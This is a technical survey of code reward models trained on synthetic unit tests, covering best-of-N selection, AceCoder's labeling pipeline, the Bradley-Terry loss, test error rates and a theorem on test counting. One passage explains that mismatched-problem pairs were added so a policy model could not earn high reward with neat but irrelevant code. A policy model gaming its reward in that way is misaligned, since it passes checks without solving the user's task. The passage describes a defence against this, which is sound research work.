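# Code Reward Models Trained on Synthetic Unit Tests and Their Evaluation by Best-of-N Selection

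## Tests, reward models and choosing among sampled programs

A code reward model is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a program and returns a single number, which should be higher the more likely the program is to be correct. It does this without running the program. Such models exist because when a language model writes a hundred programs for the same problem, some will work and others will fail, often for small reasons, and the user wants only one. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One version solved 33.5% of the problems in a standard benchmark with a single attempt at each, but for 77.4% of the problems at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have raised the success rate to 77.4% without any improvement in the model that writes the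 code.

Training a code reward model requires many programs labeled for correctness. The labels normally come from tests, but people have written good tests for only a limited number of problems. Researchers have recently addressed this shortage by having language models write tests too. These tests are easy to produce in large numbers, but some are wrong. This raises the questions of how much of the error in the tests carries over to the reward model, and whether the model picks better programs than running the generated tests directly would.

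Below, a candidate is a program sampled as a possible solution, and the policy model is the model that writes the candidates. A synthetic test is a test that a language model wrote. Hidden tests are a benchmark's own tests, used only to judge a program after it has been chosen.

### Three candidates and four tests

One example problem is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. For the list [5, 5, 4], the answer is 4 because the two fives count once. Suppose the policy model writes three candidate programs in Python.

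- Candidate A is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. It drops duplicates, sorts in ascending order and takes the second number from the end, which is correct.
- Candidate B is `sorted(xs)[-2]`. It never drops the duplicates, so it returns 5 for [5, 5, 4].
- Candidate C is `sorted(set(xs))[1]`. It counts from the wrong end and returns the second-smallest number.

A test is an input paired with an expected output. A program passes if it runs without an error and its output matches the expected one. A language model writes four tests from the problem statement alone, and a computer runs every candidate program on every test.

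| Candidate | [3, 1, 2] → 2 | [5, 5, 4] → 4 | [10, 20, 30, 40] → 30 | [9, 9, 6, 3] → 9 | Pass rate | All-pass label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3/4 | 0 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3/4 | 0 |
| C | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1/4 | 0 |

The fourth test is wrong. The second-largest distinct number in [9, 9, 6, 3] is 6, and the model that wrote the test made the same mistake as candidate B.

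*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) calls such a grid an execution table and writes it as a matrix $E$, where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. With $k$ tests, the pass rate of candidate $i$ is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j E_{ij}$. The all-pass label is the product $\prod_j E_{ij}$, which is 1 only if the candidate passes every test.

Because of the one bad test, the correct program, A, gets the label 0 under all-pass labels, just like the two broken ones, so this problem offers no example of a correct program. Under pass rates, A and B tie. Without the bad test, the programs rank correctly, with A passing 3 of 3, B passing 2 and C passing 1. If the test on [5, 5, 4] is removed instead, B passes all three remaining tests and gets the label 1, while A passes only two. A wrong test does the most harm where no correct test covers the same case.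 Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some candidate passes it and the reference solution does not, as happens with the fourth test here.

Labels can also be wrong when every test is right. All three candidates would pass if the first test were the only one. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found a real case. The problem asked for the sorted unique elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The program still passed every test in the original benchmark.

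### Two uses of the same table

The direct way to choose a program is test-count selection, which builds a new table of test results for each request. The system samples candidate programs, has a model write tests, runs every candidate on every test and keeps the candidate that passes the most. This requires a sandbox (an isolated environment where a bad program can do no harm), and the number of runs grows quickly. With 200 candidates and 100 tests, one problem takes 20,000 runs.

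The alternative is to build the tables of test results once, for a large collection of training problems, and turn them into labels. A network then learns to predict, from the text of a problem and a program, how well the program would do on tests. Scoring programs for a new problem requires no tests or program execution, only one forward pass (one calculation through the network's layers) per candidate. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its reward model chose about as well as methods that run generated unit tests, with a tenth of the latency.

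The original motive for avoiding execution at selection time was practicality rather than speed. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists three reasons: code inside a real project may depend on packages that aren't installed, unfinished code often cannot run, and a generated program might delete files. These are good reasons, but they matter much less for the short, self-contained functions used in most of the research.

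The argument for running the tests is that execution shows what a program actually does. Candidate B returns 9 for [9, 9, 6, 3], whether or not the test's expected output is correct. A reward model's score is a prediction, and *Veritas* (2026) points out that a model's verdict inherits that model's biases. But comparing a program's actual output with a wrong expected output does not help either, so the argument does not settle which method chooses better.

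The literature uses "reward model" both for models that write unit tests and for networks that score programs directly. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to CodeRM-8B, which writes tests that must be run before a candidate can be chosen. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AceCodeRM-7B, a network that outputs a score. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites both works as examples of "coding reward models". From here on, "reward model" means only a network that scores a candidate without running it, and "test generator" means a model that writes tests for execution. CodeRM-8B is therefore a test generator despite its name, and AceCodeRM-7B is a reward model.

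### The benchmarks that supply hidden tests

Five benchmarks recur in the experiments.

- HumanEval+ consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, for which Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests from 9.6 to 764.
- MBPP+ applies the same treatment to 378 short Python exercises, with 108.5 tests each on average by the count of Ficek and colleagues.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call on 139 Python libraries, and *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) describes its Hard subset of 148 as those that need more than two libraries, have longer than average solutions and defeat models more than half the time.
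- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that one can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended.
- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 human-screened tasks in which a system must fix a reported issue in a real software repository, and the tests that came with the original fix grade the result.

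Machines also helped write some of these hidden tests. For HumanEval+, ChatGPT and an automatic mutation program produced the inputs, but the expected outputs came from running a reference solution. A language model's wrong guess therefore cannot introduce an error like the one in the fourth test above. This makes hidden tests much more reliable than raw synthetic tests, but they are still imperfect because the reference solution can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

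### Best-of-N selection and its baselines

In best-of-N selection the policy model writes N candidates for a problem, a scorer rates each, and the system submits the one with the highest score. In symbols, for a problem $x$ with candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a scorer $R$, the choice is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} R(x, y_i).$$

The evaluation then runs only $y^*$ on the hidden tests and reports the share of problems on which the chosen program passes all of them. The scorer can be a reward model or the number of synthetic tests passed, so the procedure can compare the two methods on one scale. In the worked example, N is 3, and selecting by test count with ties broken by a coin toss would submit the correct program half the time.

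A best-of-N score means little without something to compare it with. The greedy baseline, which takes the least compute, is the accuracy when the model writes one program per problem by always choosing the most likely next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word). The average-sample baseline is the share of all sampled candidates that are correct, which equals the expected accuracy of picking a candidate at random. The oracle score, or pass@N, is the share of problems with at least one correct program among the N samples. No selector can beat it, because a selector can only choose from those N programs.

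Zeng and colleagues report all three for small policy models with N = 64. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Policy model | Benchmark | Average sample | Greedy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | HumanEval+ | 30.8 | 31.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HumanEval+ | 54.9 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | HumanEval+ | 80.1 | 86.0 | 95.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | LiveCodeBench | 4.0 | 7.3 | 24.3 |
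| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 13.8 | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 31.8 | 34.2 | 57.4 |

In every row the greedy program does better than the average sample. Sampling adds variety by sometimes taking less likely tokens, which lowers accuracy on average. Zeng and colleagues therefore count a reward model as effective only if it beats the greedy baseline. This seems the right standard, because anyone can get the greedy program in a single attempt. Ma and colleagues instead measure their gains from a randomly chosen candidate. With Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+, greedy decoding scores 7.3 points higher than a random candidate, so a selector that only matched greedy decoding would show a 7.3-point gain by Ma and colleagues' measure and none over the greedy baseline.

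The gap between the greedy and oracle scores is the most a selector can gain over greedy decoding. On HumanEval+, this gap is 46.9 points for Mistral and 9.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The same scorer may therefore produce a large gain with a weak policy model and a small gain with a strong one.

### From CodeT to large reward models

In June 2022, Inala and colleagues presented CodeRanker, a scorer built on CodeBERT, a small pretrained model for code. They sampled 100 programs for each training problem and ran them on the tests that came with the dataset. The scorer learned from the results to predict whether a program was right and, in most versions, what kind of error it would produce. It raised Codex's accuracy on HumanEval from 26% to 32%. CodeRanker is a forerunner of the reward models in this report, except that its training labels came from existing tests rather than synthetic ones.

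CodeT followed in July and needed no training. Chen and colleagues had the same model write both the programs and the tests, ran the programs on the tests, and ranked each program by both the tests it passed and the number of other programs that behaved identically. With the strongest Codex version then available, this raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The two papers used Codex in different ways, so their gains are not directly comparable. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 generated tests per problem.

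AceCoder introduced large reward models trained on synthetic tests in 2025. Zeng and colleagues assembled about 87,000 problems with 1.38 million machine-written tests, used the tests to label programs, and trained reward models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on those programs. They describe their work as the first to train reward models and do reinforcement learning for code with a fully automated pipeline for large-scale test synthesis. Ma and colleagues published their test generator in the same year. By 2026 some researchers had turned back to better tests. Zhu and colleagues took their labels from contest problems with verified tests and used AceCoder's reward model for comparison.

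Most of the experiments use open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The benchmarks are similarly dated. *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts frontier models at or above 95% on the original HumanEval and MBPP. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counts 57 of 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench v6 as saturated by frontier models. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97.00% by September 2026. It treats SWE-bench Verified, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench v6 as only "legacy anchors" to earlier work. OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February of that year. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

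The older benchmarks are still useful for comparing selectors when a 7-billion-parameter model writes the candidates, because greedy decoding still scores far below an oracle that picks a correct candidate whenever one exists. When a frontier model writes them, HumanEval scores can improve by at most about five points, so the gains are smaller than those reported in these experiments.

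## How test results become training labels

AceCoder trained its reward models on AceCode-87K, a dataset in which a language model wrote both the questions and the tests. Tracing the pipeline that built the dataset shows where errors enter the labels and which ones the pipeline can remove.

### From 124,006 seeds to 87,149 questions

Zeng and colleagues started with three public collections of Python programs, some with a question attached. They kept the 124,006 entries that contained a function or a class. Many of the questions were too vague to test, so they gave each entry to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a new question and about 20 tests. The new question had to resemble those on LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, and be answerable with a single function. Each test was one line of Python checking that the function returns a certain constant for certain constant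 inputs.

GPT-4o-mini generated the expected outputs based on the question, without running any program, which is why the paper describes the tests as "imagined". The prompt included the original program, but that program answers the original question, which the rewriting may have changed. The pipeline does not use the program again.

Many of these tests were wrong, so the pipeline filtered them. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote one program for each new question, and the pipeline deleted every test that program failed. It also dropped any question with fewer than five tests left, because the question was probably ambiguous. This left 87,149 questions with 1.38 million tests, and the average fell from 18.26 tests per question to 15.87. The averages imply about 2.26 million tests before filtering, so the filter removed roughly 39% of them, including those belonging to dropped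 questions. That figure is not an error rate, because the filter also deletes correct tests when the stronger model's program is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same model they later trained into the reward model. This produced about 1.4 million programs to label and, at an average of 15.87 tests each, about 22 million test runs. The runs gave each program a pass rate between 0 and 1.

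### Which programs form a pair

AceCodeRM-7B does not learn to predict the pass rate itself. It learns from pairs of programs for the same question, a winner and a loser. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their pass rates, two programs form a pair only when

$$s_w > 0.8, \qquad s_w > s_l + 0.4, \qquad s_l > 0.$$

The 0.8 threshold ensures that the winner is at least mostly right. The 0.4 gap is required because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is better. Zeng and colleagues left out programs that pass no tests because they found that many of them had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package, which reveals little about their logic.

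The main alternative is the all-pass rule, under which a winner passes every test and a loser fails at least one. Suppose a question has 16 tests and five sampled programs pass 16, 14, 8, 7 and 0 of them, for pass rates of 1.0, 0.875, 0.5, 0.4375 and 0.

| Higher pass rate | Lower pass rate | Gap | AceCoder's rule | All-pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | – | pair |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | pair | pair |
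| 1.0 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | pair | pair |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | – | pair |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | – | – |
| 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | pair | – |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | – | – |

AceCoder's rule yields three pairs, and the program with a 0.875 pass rate is the winner in one of them. The all-pass rule yields four pairs, and that program is a loser.

A network that ranked the five programs by pass rate would satisfy both sets of pairs, but only the all-pass rule pairs the 1.0 program with the 0.875 program. AceCoder's rule skips that pair. If the tests are right, the 0.875 program has a bug, and the pair trains the network to tell it apart from the correct program, as a selector must do when several candidates look plausible. If instead two of the 16 tests are wrong and the 1.0 program makes the same mistake as the model that wrote them, the 0.875 program is the correct one, and the pair trains the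 network to prefer the wrong program.

The choice of rule should depend on how reliable the tests are. If each of 16 tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a correct program passes all 16 with probability $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%, because it fails every wrong test. All-pass labels would therefore reject more than half of the correct programs. A correct program passes at least 13 tests, enough to clear the 0.8 threshold, about 99% of the time. If only 1% of the tests are wrong, it passes all of them 85% of the time, and all-pass labels become much more usable. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a question gets every test that depends on the misread part wrong.

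AceCoder's rule produced 307,509 pairs, between six and seven per question, from 46,618 of the 87,149 filtered questions. That is 53%, though the paper gives 37.34%, which is close to the share of the original seeds. The other 40,531 questions contributed nothing to the reward model. Each pair needs a winner and a loser, so the rule produces none from questions that the 7-billion-parameter model always gets right or never gets nearly right. Because that model is also the reward model's base network, the reward model learns only from questions on which its own base is inconsistent.

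### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn a language model into a scorer, Zeng and colleagues take the network's internal vector at the last token of the program and pass it through one linear layer, which outputs a single number $R(x, y)$ for question $x$ and program $y$. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the following loss on each pair:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

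This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the winner is the better program.

If the network gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The network therefore changes most on pairs where its ranking disagrees with the label. This is desirable when the labels are correct, but when the network ranks two programs correctly and the label is backwards, the wrong label changes the network more than the right one would have.

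The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every program for one question would not change it, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same question. This does not affect best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same question, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted to reject every program below a fixed score. The loss also ignores how far apart the pass rates were. Once a pair has met the conditions, pass rates of 1.0 and 0.5 count the same as 0.875 and 0.4375.

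### All-pass pairs from a reinforcement learning run

CodeScaler uses the same loss with different pairs. Zhu and colleagues apply the all-pass rule to programs from a reinforcement learning run, in which a policy model writes programs, receives a reward for those that pass the tests, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way for 250 steps, with eight programs per problem. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest, about a sixth as many as AceCoder used. The policy model improves as it trains, so its programs vary widely in quality, and the reward model trains on the output of a model that is already fairly good.

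For about 30% of the samples, Zhu and colleagues also added pairs in which the loser is a program written for a different problem. For the task of returning the second-largest distinct number, the correct candidate might win against a flawless program that reverses a string. Both programs in an ordinary pair attempt the same problem, so the network never has to check that a program addresses the question. It could do well on these pairs by learning what careful code looks like. A policy model trained against such a scorer might then learn to earn high scores with neat but irrelevant code, and the mismatched programs were added to prevent this. AceCoder's rule could not produce such pairs from pass rates, since an irrelevant program would usually pass no tests.

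CodeScaler's main model takes its labels from DeepCoder rather than from synthetic tests. DeepCoder is a collection of 24,000 problems, mostly from contests, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. The model also starts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, whereas AceCodeRM-7B starts from an ordinary coding model. CodeScaler's results are therefore evidence about reward models in general, and only indirectly about labels from synthetic tests.

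### Training on YES and NO

A reward model can also learn from single programs instead of pairs. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer for coding agents, systems that read files, edit them and run commands to fix an issue in a software repository. The scorer reads the complete record of an agent's attempt and is trained to predict one token, YES if the attempt resolved the issue and NO if it did not. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the correct token, as is usual for language models.

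When the scorer is in use, the system takes the log-probabilities of the two tokens, $l_y$ and $l_n$, and computes

$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}.$$

If the network gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, then $r = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75$. Dividing by the combined probability of YES and NO excludes the other tokens, and the score always lies between 0 and 1.

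The labels still come from running tests. An attempt is labeled YES if it passes the task's fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed, and NO otherwise. Each attempt is a separate training example, so a task on which every attempt fails still provides examples labeled NO, whereas a rule that pairs passing attempts with failing ones can't use that task.

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a reliable estimate of the probability of success. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of YES to NO examples and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the actual frequency of success. With candidates from the policy model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the error was 0.080 at two YES examples for every NO, and 0.349 at one YES for every eight NOs. Best-of-32 selection hardly changed, solving 62.0% of tasks in the first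 case and 60.2% in the second. The mix of labels mostly shifted the level of the scores and left their order largely intact, so the poor calibration would not have been detectable from selection results alone.

### How errors get into the labels

*CodeContests+* (2025) treats a set of tests as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect, and measures two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that pass, and wrong tests lower it. The true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that fail, and it falls when the tests miss too many bugs. The usual way to raise one rate can lower the other.

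*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) shows this trade-off on 257 problems. Adding generated tests to the existing ones reduced the average share of incorrect programs that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of those problems, the extra tests also lowered the pass rate of programs that had counted as correct. Some of those programs had real bugs, but in other cases the new tests were invalid, and the problem needed further filtering or removal.

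Random label errors partly cancel out over many examples, but errors from small test suites do not. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, whose problems come with about three tests each, and points out that a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. The same applies to a reward model's training pairs. If five of 16 sampled programs share a bug that the tests miss, all five become potential winners. Zhang also audited 2,821 cases from a training run in which a program passed the original tests but failed a much larger set, and confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong. The rest did not meet the audit's standard for a real bug, so the larger test set is also imperfect.

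AceCoder's filter can introduce errors of its own. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the filter model also writes candidate B, which never drops duplicates. The pipeline then deletes the test on [5, 5, 4], which is correct, and keeps the test on [9, 9, 6, 3], which is wrong. B now passes all three remaining tests, the correct candidate A passes two, and C passes one. The all-pass rule makes B the winner over both A and C. AceCoder's rule makes B the winner over C only, since the gap between B and A is too small. (Three tests would be too few for the real pipeline, but the same thing can happen with fifteen.)

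Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering helps because the surviving tests agree with each other and so "point to the same implicit program". The filter does guarantee consistency, but the program the tests agree on may still be wrong. The risk is greater because the filter model, the model that writes the candidate programs and the base of the reward model all belong to the Qwen2.5-Coder family. If they share a misreading of a problem, the filter could keep a wrong test, the candidate model could write programs that pass it, and the reward model could readily learn to score those programs as correct.

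*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often models from one family make the same mistakes. Its method has models write several programs for a problem, runs them all on the same input, and takes the most common output as the expected one, instead of asking a model to imagine it. With the three candidates above, this vote gives the right answer on [9, 9, 6, 3], where A and C return 6 and outvote B's 9, even though C is broken. It fails on [5, 5, 4], where B and C both return 5 for different reasons and outvote A's correct 4.

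On 500 problems with known answers, voting among eight programs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct output for 94.73% of the test inputs. Doubling the number of programs to 16 raised this only to 95.13%. If the programs' mistakes were independent, the extra votes should have removed more of the remaining errors. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced two of four DeepSeek-R1 programs with two from a Qwen model, and accuracy rose from 89.91% to 92.55%. The 89.91% is odd because four DeepSeek-R1 programs had scored 94.39% in the first experiment, so the gain is more informative than either figure. It suggests that a filter from another model family would catch some errors that AceCoder's filter misses.

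A bug in the original program in AceCoder's prompt is another possible source of error, because it could lead to tests that require the buggy behavior. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measures this effect by running generated tests on a buggy program and its repaired version. Some tests pass only on the buggy version, so they require the bug. But more than 90% of the tests that pass on buggy code also pass on the repaired code, so this is probably a minor source of wrong labels.

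### Error rates in synthetic tests

Zeng and colleagues do not report how many of their 1.38 million surviving tests are wrong. Measurements from 2026 on comparable tests give a rough range.

Without filtering, about a quarter of the expected outputs can be wrong. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) checks 1,039 generated tests for programming problems from the APPS dataset against reference solutions, and finds that 75.6% have the correct expected output. These tests are meant to expose bugs in a particular program, so they may be harder to get right than AceCoder's. At that rate, a correct program would pass all of 16 independent tests only about 1% of the time and reach AceCoder's 0.8 threshold only 43% of the time. Labels made from such tests would be close to useless under the all-pass rule and poor under the 0.8 threshold, so the tests need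 filtering.

Voting does better. When Wu and colleagues checked 150 of their synthetic tasks by hand, the voted outputs were correct for 87.3%. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tests whose expected output was empty because the task had not specified an output format. The researchers added a simple rule to detect these. How the inputs are generated also matters. In a comparison on contest problems, known-correct solutions passed 77.4% of the tests when a model wrote the inputs directly, and 87.9% when it wrote a program to generate them.

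Some high failure rates reported for generated tests have little bearing on labels. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) finds that only 40–50% of plainly generated unit tests for existing software are usable, often because the model invents extra classes that prevent the code from compiling. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi and Luo (2026) found that 19.7% of 14,320 generated tests failed to run successfully, and only 15.6% of those failures involved a wrong expected output. AceCoder's pipeline would delete a test that crashes on every program, because it would also crash on the filter model's program. The danger to labels comes from tests that run normally but expect the wrong answer.

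Shi and Luo also found that models concentrate on ordinary inputs and tend to leave out unusual values and error conditions, even for simple functions. A filter that only deletes tests cannot add the missing ones, and it may make the gap worse, because the filter model's own program is most likely to fail on unusual inputs.

Better test writing can help with coverage. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues have a model write one program that generates inputs and another that checks whether they meet the problem's constraints. They then get the expected outputs from a known-correct solution. Depending on the model, only about 50–70% of the generated tests passed validation. The tests written by DeepSeek-R1 caught 95.6% of a set of deliberately wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the tests that came with the problems. Those original tests came from contest websites, but about 4,000 of the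 problems had five tests or fewer, so curated tests can be sparse too.

A stricter alternative to AceCoder's filter is to check tests against programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *Aletheia* (2026) uses contest problems with about 25 synthetic tests each, and keeps a problem only if its tests have true positive and true negative rates above 0.9 on programs submitted by contest participants. This checks whether the tests reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones, whereas AceCoder's filter checks only for disagreement with one program. But it requires correct and incorrect submissions for every problem, and AceCoder's newly written questions have none.

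### Does cleaner labeling improve the reward model?

Zeng and colleagues tested their filter by training one reward model on the filtered tests and another on the unfiltered ones. Each model then chose among 16 candidates. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the average covers nine benchmark settings.

| Policy model | Tests used for labels | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average |
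|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | unfiltered | 65.9 | 61.4 | 25.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | filtered | 70.7 | 64.3 | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | unfiltered | 86.0 | 72.2 | 36.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | filtered | 82.9 | 74.9 | 40.1 | 57.6 |

Filtering raised the average by 2.5 points for Llama and by 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder. For Llama, scores rose in every benchmark setting. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they rose by 3.2 points on LiveCodeBench but fell by about 3 on HumanEval+, or five of that benchmark's 164 problems.

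More surprisingly, even the reward model trained on unfiltered tests beat greedy decoding, by 4.3 points for Llama (from an average of 40.9) and 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder (from 55.2). More than half of the total gain came without any filtering. The reward model evidently learns something useful from very noisy labels, probably because AceCoder's wide margins keep out many of the pairs that a few bad tests could reverse. The reward model's base model also matters. Building it on Llama-3.1 instead of Qwen2.5-Coder lowered the Llama average by 6.1 points, more than twice as much as leaving out the filter did.

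To compare the types of label, Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler in which a winner needed only a pass rate above 0.7 instead of passing every test. In best-of-8 selection, the all-pass version averaged 42.88% over four benchmarks and the looser version 42.41%. The all-pass version was ahead on every benchmark, but by no more than 0.94 points, and its lead of 0.05 points on the 467 Codeforces problems is less than one problem. They attribute the difference to errors in the looser version's winners. That is plausible, but the effect is small and the setting favors strict labels, because DeepCoder's tests have been checked against official solutions and a correct program rarely fails one. The calculation above suggests that strict labels would discard many correct programs with tests like AceCoder's, and this experiment cannot show which rule would do better in that case.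 Zhu and colleagues also did not test AceCoder's exact rule, which has a 0.8 threshold and a required gap.

In the comparison most relevant to synthetic tests, Zhu and colleagues trained another version of their reward model on programs and test results from KodCode, a synthetic dataset for which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests and checked one against the other. They then used each reward model to train the same policy model on a third dataset. The reward model trained on DeepCoder's verified tests led to a policy model that scored higher on all three benchmarks they report: 24.50% against 23.79% on LiveCodeBench, 30.75% against 28.19% on CodeContests, and 15.95% against 11.58% on Codeforces.

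This supports the view that verified tests make better labels, but it does not isolate the effect of the tests. The two datasets also contain different problems, and DeepCoder's come largely from programming contests, like the benchmarks on which the gap was widest. The outcome measured is also the quality of a policy model after reinforcement learning, which may not reflect how well the reward model selects programs. A cleaner experiment would label the same programs twice, once with synthetic tests and once with verified ones, and train a reward model on each set of labels.

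Shum and colleagues, who drew tasks from several collections of repository issues, also found that the source of the labels affected how well a scorer worked. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the AUC was 0.814 for a scorer trained on the SWE-rebench collection alone, 0.776 for one trained on SWE-Gym alone, and 0.802 for one trained on both. A later audit, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Faulty labels may explain part of SWE-Gym's weaker result, although the collections differ in other ways.

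## When counting passed tests finds the correct program

Wrong tests spoil training labels and mislead systems that run tests at selection time. But a test suite with many mistakes can still rank a correct program first, because a wrong test only does harm when a wrong program passes it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into an exact condition in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. They needed the condition for CURE, a method that trains a single model to write both programs and tests.

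### The average lead per test

The analysis compares one correct program with one wrong program on $m$ synthetic tests. It assumes that the correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Three probabilities describe everything else:

- $p_u$ is the probability that a test is correct.
- $p_{01}$ is the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test.
- $p_{00}$ is the probability that the wrong program passes an incorrect test.

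The correct program's lead grows by one when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$. The lead shrinks by one when the test is incorrect and the wrong program passes it, which has probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. Otherwise both programs get the same result. The average change per test is therefore

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

In the earlier example of the second-largest distinct number, three of the four tests were correct. Candidate B passed two of those three and also the incorrect one, so $\mu = \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = 0$, which is why A and B tied. Against candidate C, $\mu$ is 0.5, so A led by two after four tests.

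The theorem says that if the tests are independent, the probability that the correct program passes more of them tends to 1 as $m$ grows if and only if $\mu$ is positive. In that case

$$P(\text{correct program passes more tests}) \ge 1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}.$$

If $\mu$ is negative, the probability tends to 0.

If 70% of the tests are correct, and the wrong program passes 60% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones, then $\mu = 0.28 - 0.03 = 0.25$. If instead only 40% are correct, and the wrong program passes 80% of the correct tests and 20% of the incorrect ones, then $\mu = 0.08 - 0.12 = -0.04$. The next table gives the chance that the correct program wins, counting a tie as half a win.

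| Number of tests | $\mu = 0.25$ | $\mu = -0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 39.4% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | 18.5% |

In the second case, every additional test makes selection worse, and with 1,000 tests the correct program would win only about 0.2% of the time.

Rearranging $\mu > 0$ gives the test accuracy that counting requires:

$$p_u > \frac{p_{00}}{1 - p_{01} + p_{00}}.$$

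The threshold is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second. Most of the tests can therefore be wrong as long as wrong programs seldom pass them. The same condition applies to training labels, since $\mu$ is also the expected difference between the two programs' pass rates. When $\mu$ is negative, pairs built from pass rates will tend to rank the wrong program above the correct one.

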